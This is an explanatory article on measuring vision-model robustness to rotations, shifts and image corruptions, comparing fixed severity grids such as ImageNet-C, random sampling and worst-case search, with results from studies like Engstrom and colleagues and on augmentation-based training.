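# Worst-case search versus random sampling when testing vision models under natural image transformations

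## What are the three ways of choosing test transformations?

A vision model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the main object. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on a set of test images that people have labelled. Images from cameras in use are seldom as tidy as the test images, because the camera may be tilted, the light may change, there may be fog, or the object may be off-centre. To measure how one of these changes affects accuracy, a tester applies a transformation that imitates it to the labelled images and counts the correct answers again.

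Unlike measuring plain accuracy, testing a model on rotated images requires choosing which angles to use. A rotation can be 2 degrees or 29, and nobody can run the model at every angle in between. The tester can fix a few angles in advance and use them on every image, draw angles at random, or search for an angle at which the model fails. The same model can get very different accuracy figures from these methods.

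### Transformations, loss and margin

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $f(x)$ for the model's answer. A transformation $T$ takes the image and a short list of numbers $\theta$, the transformation parameters, and returns the altered image $T(x;\theta)$. Rotation combined with shift needs three numbers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate by an angle $\alpha$ around the centre and then shift by $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ pixels, so that the pixel at $(u,v)$ moves to

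$$u' = u\cos\alpha - v\sin\alpha + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\alpha + v\cos\alpha + \delta v .$$

Most transformed pixels land between whole pixel positions, so the software interpolates their values from neighbouring pixels. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds a scaling factor, for a total of four parameters. JPEG compression has one parameter, the quality factor. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fog, which has two parameters, density and frequency.

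The parameter range $\Theta$ is the set of values the test allows, such as all rotations up to 30 degrees either way. Liu and colleagues always include a value that leaves the image unchanged, so a model that gets the original image wrong also fails the worst-case test on it.

Weather effects can add extra randomness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) presents a benchmark in which every image gets its own fog cloud, even at the same severity. The cloud pattern is therefore a hidden parameter, and the tester must hold it fixed or sample it along with the other parameters.

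A classifier computes a score $F_k$ for each class $k$ and answers with the class that scores highest. Right or wrong is a coarse signal, so searches work with something finer. One option is the loss, a number that typically rises as the probability given to the right class falls; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The other is the margin, the score of the right class minus the best wrong one:

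$$m(\theta) = F_y(T(x;\theta)) - \max_{k\neq y} F_k(T(x;\theta)).$$

The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. If it shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1 as the angle grows, the tester learns that larger angles are bringing the model closer to an error, even though every answer so far has been correct. Wang and colleagues search the whole parameter range for the smallest margin, and if it is above zero, the model is robust on that image.

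The transformation with the highest loss may not be the one with the lowest margin. Suppose that at one angle the model gives the right class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. Its answer is correct, with a cross-entropy of about 0.92. At another angle, the right class gets 0.45 and a single wrong class gets 0.55. That answer is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only about 0.80. A search for the highest loss would choose the first angle and miss the failure at the second, unless it also checked whether each answer was correct. A search for the lowest margin would choose the second angle, where the margin is −0.10 rather than +0.10.

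### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

For a single image, the failure fraction $p(x)$ is the probability that a transformation drawn at random from the range makes the model err. The draw follows some stated distribution $r$, for example one in which all angles are equally likely. Average-case accuracy is an expectation over images and over $\theta$:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{P}_{\theta\sim r}\big[f(T(x;\theta)) = y\big] = 1 - \mathbb{E}[p(x)].$$

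Worst-case accuracy counts an image only if the model gets it right under every allowed transformation:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big[f(T(x;\theta)) = y \ \text{ for every } \theta\in\Theta\big].$$

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pair as training goals. The average-case goal uses the expected loss over random perturbations. The worst-case goal uses the supremum, the smallest value that the loss never exceeds, which under right-or-wrong scoring equals one if any allowed perturbation causes an error. Related papers call the per-image quantity $1-p(x)$ probabilistic robustness, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, around it. These formulas mostly concern noise added to pixels, but they also apply to natural transformations when $T(x;\theta)$ replaces the noisy image.

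The distribution $r$ appears only in the first definition. If a tester replaces equally likely angles with a bell curve centred on zero, average-case accuracy will usually change, but worst-case accuracy will stay the same. Both measures require deciding which conditions to include, but only the average also requires an assumption about how often each one occurs.

Worst-case accuracy can never exceed average-case accuracy. An image that passes at every parameter value counts as 1 in both measures, while an image that fails at any value counts as 0 in the worst case and as its chance of passing, $1-p(x)$, in the average. The gap is therefore widest when many images fail, each at only a few parameter values. *Lost in Translation* (2024) uses a similar pair of measures for small image shifts, and its adversarial figure is also lower by definition.

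Liu and colleagues require that a robustness measure never make a model look more robust when the range of transformations widens. Worst-case accuracy meets this requirement because a wider range only adds ways to fail, but average-case accuracy does not. For example, if a model gets an image wrong only between 10 and 20 degrees, it errs half the time when angles are drawn evenly from 0 to 20, and a quarter of the time when they are drawn evenly from 0 to 40. Its average accuracy rises from 50% to 75% although the model has not changed.

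Both definitions compare the model's answer with the correct label. Other papers, such as Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), compare it with the model's own answer on the original image. The rule that decides what counts as wrong is called the test oracle. A model that calls a bus a truck at every angle would fail the first comparison but pass the second. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) treats the two as separate requirements, correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation. Prediction-preservation has the practical advantage of needing no labels on the test images.

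### Choosing points and summarising results

Testing a model requires choosing which transformation parameter values to test and how to summarize the results as a single number. These two decisions are easy to confuse.

There are three ways to choose test transformations. A preset list applies the same transformations to every image, as in severity benchmarks such as Hendrycks and Dietterich's, which has five strengths per corruption type. Random sampling draws transformations from a distribution without using the model's earlier outputs. A guided search uses those outputs to choose the next transformation, for instance by following the slope of the loss.

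For the summary there are two. The tester can average over all evaluations, or can keep only the worst result for each image. Combining the decisions gives the methods that go by familiar names:

| How the points are chosen | Average over all evaluations | Worst result per image |
|---|---|---|
| Preset list, same for every image | Fixed severity grid | Grid search |
| Random draws | Estimate of average-case accuracy | Worst-of-k |
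| Guided by earlier answers | No clear meaning | Upper bound on worst-case accuracy |

Grid search tries every point of a regular lattice. Its points are preset, like those of a severity benchmark, but it counts as a search because it keeps the worst result for each image. Worst-of-k draws $k$ random values for each image and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Neither method uses the model's results to choose which values to try. Both give an upper bound on worst-case accuracy over a continuous range, since the model may fail at an untested value.

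One cell in the table is empty because a guided search concentrates its evaluations on transformations where the model does poorly. Their average depends on the search algorithm and is a poor estimate of how often the model fails. A tester who wants an average has to draw a separate random sample or correct for the bias in the searched points.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, summarise the same trials in two ways. Their Instance Flip Rate is the share of all trials in which the model's answer changes, and their Image Vulnerability is the share of images on which at least one trial changes it. Liu and colleagues instead vary how they choose test points, picking parameter values either at random or at equal spacing. In both cases, their summary depends on the extremes, such as the greatest distance between any two of the resulting embeddings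 (the lists of numbers by which a model represents an image).

The choice of summary alone can greatly change the reported accuracy. Suppose ten images each get the same five rotations, and the model errs in five of the 50 evaluations, for an average accuracy of 90%. If the five errors fall on five different images, only the other five images pass every rotation, so worst-case accuracy over the tested rotations is 50%. If all five errors fall on one image, the other nine pass every rotation, and worst-case accuracy is 90%. A tester can't distinguish these cases using the average alone, because it is 90% in both.

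| | Errors on five images | Errors on one image |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Failure fraction of each affected image | 1 in 5 | 5 in 5 |

The right-hand model fails on only one image, but at all five angles. The left-hand model fails on half the images, each at only one angle, so a tester who tried one random angle per image would most likely see about one error in ten images.

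Worst-case accuracy, as defined above, uses the worst transformation for each image separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the usual worst-case notion differently, as the minimum, over perturbations, of accuracy on the whole distribution of images. Read literally, this formula uses the single perturbation that most reduces accuracy across all images. In the example, if the five errors fall on five images at five different angles, accuracy is 90% at each angle, so this formula gives 90%. Robey and colleagues put the supremum inside the average, which lets each image have its own worst transformation and gives 50%.

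### Which transformations may the range include?

All of this assumes that the transformation preserves the correct label, which it may not. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a paper on training image classifiers, drops rotation for house-number digits because a 6 can turn into a 9, and drops horizontal shifts because an 8 pushed half out of the frame looks like a 3. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) points out that a large vertical shift can also push the object completely out of view, in which case no label is correct.

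Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, distinguish invalid images from images whose label has changed. An image is valid if a human expert can confidently give it some label from the task, even if that label differs from the original. The upside-down 6 is valid because it is still a digit, though it now reads as a 9. A valid image also need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look odd and still plainly be a dog. Programs that generate test images generally make small changes to a labelled image, on the assumption that these changes keep the label.

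A small invalid region in the range of transformations lowers worst-case accuracy far more than average-case accuracy. Suppose a tester allows rotations through the full circle, and a 6 reads as a 9 whenever it is within 20 degrees of upside down. Uniformly sampled angles fall in that region in 40 cases out of 360. A model that reads those images as 9s, as a person would, loses about 11 percentage points of average-case accuracy on the sixes. Its worst-case accuracy on them drops to zero, because a competent search will always find an angle in that region, where the model's correct answer is counted as a failure.

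*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite danger for pixel noise. The paper assumes a labelling oracle that gives every image its true label, or a garbage class if no label fits. If the allowed changes are large enough to change the true label, a model can pass the test only by giving the original label, which is wrong for the altered image.

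Engstrom and colleagues limit rotation to 30 degrees and shift to roughly a tenth of the image size in each direction, to keep the images visually similar. A single limit on the parameter works less well for brightness or contrast because, as Hu and colleagues point out, brightening a dark image makes objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one hides them. They therefore limit the visible change to the image instead of the parameter, and set the limit at the point where people's recognition starts to suffer, so the permitted brightness factors differ from image to image. This approach seems sounder where people's performance is a sensible standard, but it requires experiments with people for each task and kind of image.

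These tests have far fewer parameters than the better-known tests using adversarial pixel noise, where a tester may change every pixel slightly as long as the total change stays below a limit. Rotation and shift have three parameters at any image size, while even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to adjust. A limit on pixel change is also a poor way to measure a rotation, which can alter a great many pixel values while the picture looks much the same to a person.

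With three parameters, trying every point on a lattice is practical. Engstrom and colleagues use five values for each direction of shift and 31 angles, or 775 combinations per image. Adding five scaling factors would bring that to 3,875. Each further parameter multiplies the count again, so exhaustive search soon requires a lot of computation even for natural transformations. It is impossible for pixel noise, where even two settings for each of the 3,072 values give a number of combinations with 925 digits.

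## What does a fixed severity grid measure, and what does it miss?

The standard example of a fixed severity grid is ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That makes 75 altered versions of each image, or 3.75 million images in total. Three of the types add noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Developers can use four extra types, such as speckle noise and spatter on the lens, to check a model while building it without tuning it to the 15 in the test.

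A severity level is only a label for a parameter setting that the designers picked. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, a test of models that answer questions about images, use 42 corruption types at three levels and seven on/off changes such as mirroring, for 133 settings in all. Some of their levels are:

| Corruption | Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
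| Rotation | degrees | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Darkening | brightness factor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fog | opacity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| JPEG compression | quality | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Glass blur | blur width | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Several of the transformation types come from ImageNet-C, but their values do not, so the same severity level can mean different things in the two benchmarks. A 30-degree rotation and a brightness factor of 0.1 also both count as "high", although nothing ensures that they are equally severe.

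### Mean corruption error

To get one number per corruption type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. With $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$,

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c .$$

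Fog usually obscures an object more than a change of brightness does, so dividing by AlexNet's error makes scores on easy and hard corruptions more comparable. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%. This means that it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the corruption types, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of images. The figure is 57% for brightness changes and 89% for glass blur.

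Any baseline model can put corruptions on a common scale, but the choice of baseline also sets how much each corruption counts. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, but the choice can decide which of two models scores better. In the invented example below, model A scores better when the baseline errs on 50% of foggy images and 80% of noisy ones, and model B scores better if those two error rates are swapped.

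| | Error in fog | Error in noise | mCE, reference errs 50% / 80% | mCE, reference errs 80% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 67.5% | 78.8% |
| Model B | 40% | 48% | 70.0% | 73.0% |

A second measure, relative mCE, subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing by AlexNet's result, so it tracks how much corruption increases a model's error. ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, so corruption increases its error slightly more than AlexNet's, even though ResNet-50 makes fewer errors in total.

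### Current use and strengths

Researchers still report results in this form. The main table in *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives mCE on ImageNet-C and three related image sets. The paper's training method lowers ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.4%. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports plain average accuracy over 19 corruption types at five severities, without a reference model. One of its networks classifies 96.6% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and averages 87.1% on the corrupted ones.

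A fixed severity grid tests every model on the same images, so no model can look better because it had luckier random draws or a less thorough search. The tester doesn't have to choose or defend a search budget. The number of evaluations is known in advance and is 75 per image, compared with 775 for the lattice of rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues use. Results also stay comparable from year to year. For example, the 76.7% that Yang and colleagues give for ordinary ResNet-50 is the figure from 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common dataset to stop researchers from changing the criteria or picking favourable results.

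Results are repeatable only if tests use the same images and the same reference errors. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had already used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, and it names the earlier paper that supplied its AlexNet figures.

Developers can train on a public list of corruptions. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) repair a separate network for each corruption type by training it further on images corrupted at severity 3, then test at all five severities. Their mCE on CIFAR-10 is 30.4%, against 42.5% for AugMix, which trains on general mixtures of image changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to disclose it clearly. Zhang and colleagues do disclose it, but their figure measures performance on corruptions the networks were trained on, so it is little evidence of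 how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

### Failures between the levels

Five severity levels can leave much of a corruption's range untested. To measure how much, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used a score for visual change that runs from 0 for an unaltered image to 1 when no visual information survives. They divided this scale into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. They then built their own test sets by drawing parameter values at random, with a fifth as many images per corruption as ImageNet-C.

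| Corruption | Range covered by ImageNet-C | Range covered by random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

Gaps in the severity grid can change which model scores higher. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images in the milder half of the scale. Of two networks trained on artistically stylised images, one scores higher than the other on ImageNet-C but lower over the full range of severities.

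Shen and colleagues' results are good evidence that preset levels omit whole stretches of a range. They are weaker evidence about failures confined to a narrow range between two levels, because the curve they fit can only fall as visual change grows, so it smooths over such failures. Their visual score also doesn't apply to rotation or shift.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) instead records a failure point for each image, the lowest strength of a change at which a classifier gets the image wrong. It uses an image generator to apply 14 changes of adjustable strength, such as heavier snow or a more cartoon-like style. Under snow, failures accumulate gradually as the strength increases. Under the cartoon style, most failure points lie near a strength of 1.5, so tests at 1 and 2 would give very different impressions of the classifier. The generator allows finer steps, but the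 published image set has only five levels besides the unshifted images, so it can only place a failure point between two neighbouring levels.

### Failures that depend on the image

The same parameter value can barely affect one image and ruin another, as in Hu and colleagues' example of brightening. At severity 5, the top of the scale, the object may no longer be visible, and a wrong answer on such an image is not evidence about the model. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses the ImageNet-C corruptions for another purpose, leaves out this level because the damage often obscures the object.

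Average accuracy also does not show how many individual answers change. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with pictures, Saxena and colleagues find that low-severity corruption turns 2.16% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right. Almost 4% of answers therefore switch between right and wrong, but accuracy falls by only 0.42 points.

Failures can also be very unevenly spread. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested driving models against eight attacks and found that the model's output never flipped on 26.5% of the video clips, flipped under some attacks on 71%, and flipped under all eight on 2.5%. Two attacks with the same average error could differ in how often they produced severe errors.

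This blind spot comes mostly from averaging. Running all 75 settings gives a result for every image at every setting, so counting the images that the model classifies correctly at all 75 requires no further tests. Papers that report only mCE omit this count.

### Failures under combined corruptions

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but a photo taken at dusk may have low light, motion blur and noise together. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) combined four ImageNet-C corruptions (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation), each at six levels including "none". They ran an image classifier on 10,000 images under each of the $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations. A grid of single corruptions would include only 20 of those settings, plus the clean images.

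Enough corruptions will eventually break any model, so the search looked for combinations that greatly reduce accuracy while the image still resembles the original. It kept each combination that no other could beat on one of these criteria without doing worse on the other. The resulting set includes single corruptions and mixtures of two, three and four. A grid that tests one corruption at a time would therefore miss some of the most informative failures.

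Extending the grid to cover combinations of corruptions is impractical. All 15 ImageNet-C types at six levels each would give about 470 billion combinations, most of which would probably degrade the images too much to be worth testing.

### Failures at a milder level than one already passed

A model that copes with severity 3 of a corruption may not cope with severity 1 or 2, though people often read a severity grid as if it would. Saxena and colleagues looked for cases where a milder level reduced a model's accuracy more than a harsher one. They found at least one such reversal in 30.2% of model-corruption pairs on MMBench, a set of questions about what a picture shows, and in 56.1% on MMMU-Pro.

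Those percentages probably overstate the problem. The tests used 869 and 532 questions, and a reversal counts even if it depends on a single question. Fixed random seeds ensure that a rerun gives the same reversals, but a new sample of questions might not. Chance reversals are more likely on MMMU-Pro, where the models depend less on the picture. Removing the picture lowers their scores by 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

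On MMBench, glass blur lowers the Qwen models' scores by 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points at low, middle and high severity, and the InternVL models' scores by 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. Both model families do worst at the mildest setting, which makes the result harder to dismiss. The severity levels follow how blurred the picture looks to a person, which is evidently not what determines how much these models' scores drop.

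Reversals also occur in robotics, though this example is small. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robot-control model succeeds in 61.0%, 63.5% and 61.0% of trials as image compression gets stronger. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which varies a robot's hardware setup, sensibly scores each model by the harshest level it passes before its first failure, so a later pass cannot cancel an earlier failure. With a pass mark of 80% success, only one of eight models tolerates a change of camera position up to level 3. This method still assumes that models don't fail between the tested levels.

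### The worst score over corruptions

A tester can keep the preset list and report the worst result instead of the mean. On MMBench, the nine main models in Saxena and colleagues' study lose between 26.3 and 33.9 points under the worst of the 133 settings, but roughly 2 to 4 points on average across all settings. For all nine, the worst setting is a strong upsampling that alters the image's resolution.

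The two summaries can also separate models differently. Qwen3-VL-30B has an mCE of 62.9% and InternVL3.5-14B has 92.0%, a wide gap, yet both lose 29.4 points in their worst setting. (The reference model here is Gemma-3-12B, so these figures do not compare with ImageNet-C scores.)

A worst-over-corruptions score applies one setting to all images, so it is not worst-case accuracy as defined earlier. Molmo2-8B's accuracy falls from 88.4% to 54.5% under strong upsampling. The model may get some of the remaining images wrong under glass blur or rotation, so the share it gets right under all 133 settings is at most 54.5%. The score also depends heavily on the harshest setting the designers chose to include.

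### What the mean is an average of

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions, with probabilities that approximate how often each one occurs in the real world. The grid instead gives each of its 75 settings equal weight, so the heaviest fog counts as much as the lightest, and snow counts as much as JPEG compression, even for a camera used inside a warehouse. Noise gets a fifth of the total weight because the list includes three kinds of it, although Shen and colleagues found that all three affect people's recognition in much the same way. Dividing by AlexNet's errors then changes the weights again, but not to reflect how often each corruption occurs.

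Suppose a model errs on 10% of images at severities 1 to 3, on 40% at severity 4 and on 80% at severity 5. Its mean error over the grid is 30%. If the five severities made up 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1% of the conditions in use, its error rate would be 11.9%. In a place with frequent heavy fog, it could be well above 30%. Random sampling also needs a realistic distribution, but the tester at least has to state one.

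A fixed grid can compare models without realistic weights when one model has the lower error in every setting, because that model ranks higher under any weighting of the settings. When the models' error curves cross, the ranking can depend on the weights. Dünkel and colleagues found that, as images took on a painted style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low settings and worse at high ones. They recommend reporting accuracy at each level for this reason, although they also give a single score relative to AlexNet.

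Accepting the reply also means dropping part of the original claim for ImageNet-C, which the paper's abstract describes as "showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". A ranking can help an engineer choose between two networks, but both may still fail too often to be used.

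## How far apart are random and worst-case accuracy for rotation and translation?

In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues measured random accuracy and estimated worst-case accuracy on the same images, and later studies have reused much of their design.

### The original experiment

The experiment used MNIST (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The networks were standard for the time, with a small convolutional network for the digits and residual networks for the two photograph sets, including ResNet-50 for ImageNet. All tests allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, or 24 pixels for the larger ImageNet images. Black filled the gaps at the edges.

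Engstrom and colleagues chose the transformations in four ways. They drew one at random for each image, drew ten at random and kept the worst, and tried all 775 points of their lattice. They also ran a gradient search, which started from random parameter values and took 200 small steps in whichever direction raised the loss. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

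| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search (775 points) | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is lower under grid search than under one random transformation by 68 points on MNIST, 58 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet. Random accuracy is a poor guide to grid accuracy here. The MNIST network classifies 94% of randomly transformed images correctly, far more than the ImageNet network, but its grid accuracy is lower. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradient search was about as poor at finding errors as a single random transformation, because the loss has many small local peaks where the search gets stuck.

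Similar gaps can come from different patterns of failure. On MNIST, 74% of the digits fail somewhere on the lattice, but a random transformation causes an error only 6% of the time, so those digits fail at roughly 8% of transformations on average. On CIFAR-10, 97% of the images fail somewhere, at roughly 40% of transformations on average. Engstrom and colleagues report that most images have only a few harmful transformations, while a sizeable minority fail at a fifth of the lattice or more. That description fits MNIST best, where about 10% of the digits that the network classified correctly before transformation fail at a fifth or more of the points.

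Rotation does more damage than shift, as separate tests of each show:

| | One random shift | Worst shift on the grid | One random rotation | Worst rotation on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 | 89.8 | 95.7 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 66.2 | 75.4 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet | 73.2 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 45.0 |

Testing rotation and translation separately can miss many failures. On MNIST, 10.2% of digits fail under some shift and 29.0% under some rotation, so at most 39.2% fail under one or the other. The full grid, which combines shifts and rotations, finds failures on 74.0%. At least a third of all digits therefore fail on the grid only when the two are combined.

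### Are the failures real?

Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, so the network might fail because it is missing something it needs. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every image before transforming it, so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Grid accuracy was still far below accuracy under one random transformation, at 6.6% against 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% against 46.6% on ImageNet, so lost content can't explain this gap. Without the border, grid accuracy on ImageNet was higher, at 31.4%.

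The filling at the edges does matter, though. In another CIFAR-10 check, Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. An ordinary network did very badly with either filling. A network trained on randomly transformed images with black filling scored 59.9% on the grid when the test also used black, but 40.6% when it used mirroring, so some of what it had learned was evidently specific to black corners. A grid accuracy figure therefore applies to one way of filling the gaps, and a report should state which.

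Engstrom and colleagues also plotted which angles caused errors on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet images. The bad angles for each image were scattered across the range, with correct answers in between. A network that classifies an image correctly at 10 and 20 degrees may therefore fail at 15, and even the lattice, with its 2-degree steps, could miss failures.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, measured how much the 775-point lattice misses by comparing it with a finer lattice of 7,500 points, made of ten values for each direction of shift and 75 angles. On small images, the finer search lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. For one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.3%.

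This is good evidence that 775 points are nearly enough for small images, at least for the networks compared, which had all trained on difficult transformations. It is weaker support for the ImageNet figure, because five values across a range of 48 pixels leave 12 pixels between neighbouring shifts, and *Lost in Translation* reports that a one-pixel shift can change ResNet-50's answer on about 14% of images. The ImageNet network's true worst-case accuracy may therefore be well below 31.4%.

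### Training on random or on difficult transformations

The usual remedy is augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. Engstrom and colleagues compared random augmentation, which gives each training image one random rotation and shift, with worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random transformations of each image, runs the network on all ten and trains on the one with the highest loss. Worst-of-10 training is about six times slower. Standard training already includes random crops, so the team also trained networks without crops.

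| Training | ImageNet, untransformed | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, grid | CIFAR-10, untransformed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 70.8 | 59.1 | 16.5 | 90.3 | 54.6 | 1.9 |
| Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| Random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |

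On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raises grid accuracy from almost nothing to 59%. On ImageNet it barely changes grid accuracy and lowers accuracy on untransformed images by ten points, while worst-of-10 training adds 21 points on the grid without that drop. A tester who used only random transformations would measure a difference of under 5 points between the two ImageNet networks, which are 20 points apart on the grid. Random augmentation probably improves grid accuracy less because a random draw usually lands on a transformation the network already handles, so the network gets little training on the few it doesn't.

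Training a network to resist adversarial pixel noise does not protect it against rotation and shift. A digit network trained this way scored 1.2% on the grid, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network.

Another method, voting, needs no new training. The program makes several small random transformations of the incoming image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. Combined with worst-of-10 training, voting raised the best grid accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. However, it cut the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on untransformed images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

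Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and added a penalty to the training loss. With $F(x)$ for the network's scores on the original image and $x'$ for a difficult transformed copy, training minimises

$$\ell\big(F(x'),y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F(x'),F(x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the transformed copy. The second, $D$, measures how far the network's class probabilities move between the original and the copy, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The network must then be both right and consistent. Grid accuracy, averaged over five training runs, came out as follows:

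| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.5 | 18.9 |
| Random augmentation | 58.3 | 82.6 |
| Random transformations with penalty | 73.2 | 90.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 71.2 | 90.4 |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 77.5 | 92.7 |

The penalty makes one random transformation about as useful as the worst of ten, with much less computation. Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using grid accuracy on the test images, which makes the penalised networks look slightly better than they are. But they found gains over a wide range of values, so this choice can't account for all of the improvement.

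They also tested networks designed to handle some rotations. One of these, G-ResNet44, has quarter turns and mirror images built in. It scored only 16.9% on the CIFAR-10 grid with standard training and 71.6% when random rotations were added to training. The 16.9% is less surprising than it looks, because handling quarter turns doesn't help with a tilt of 17 degrees.

Yang and colleagues prove that robustness to worst-case transformations need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, given unlimited data and transformations that leave the label unchanged. Consistent with this, worst-of-10 training raised accuracy on untransformed images from 95.5% to 96.0% in their house-number experiments. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.1% to 91.8%.

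*Beyond Lp Norms*, a later study by Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, seems to contradict the advantage of worst-of-10 training. It tested 24 kinds of transformation by taking the worst of 50 random draws. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on one random transformation matched worst-of-10 training with a sixth of the computation. Training on random rotations alone raised accuracy under the worst of 50 rotations from 50% to 82.7%.

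Two differences explain much of the disagreement. Sehwag and colleagues started from networks trained with no augmentation, which leaves more room to improve. Random augmentation also looks much better in Engstrom and colleagues' figures when compared with the network without crops, raising grid accuracy from 16.5% to 32.9%. The subset also has only ten classes, so there are fewer similar ones to confuse. Random augmentation may well be enough for such an easy task. On CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet set, the evidence favours worst-of-10 training.

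### Newer image classifiers

Most later tests on newer classifiers cover only shifts. *Lost in Translation* imitates a small turn of the camera by moving the crop window over a larger picture, so that content enters on one side and leaves on the other. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stays in view at every shift. The figures below are the percentage of images on which the network's prediction stayed the same under a random shift and under the worst one.

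| Network | Up to 1 pixel, random | Up to 1 pixel, worst | Up to 9 pixels, random | Up to 9 pixels, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 84.2 |
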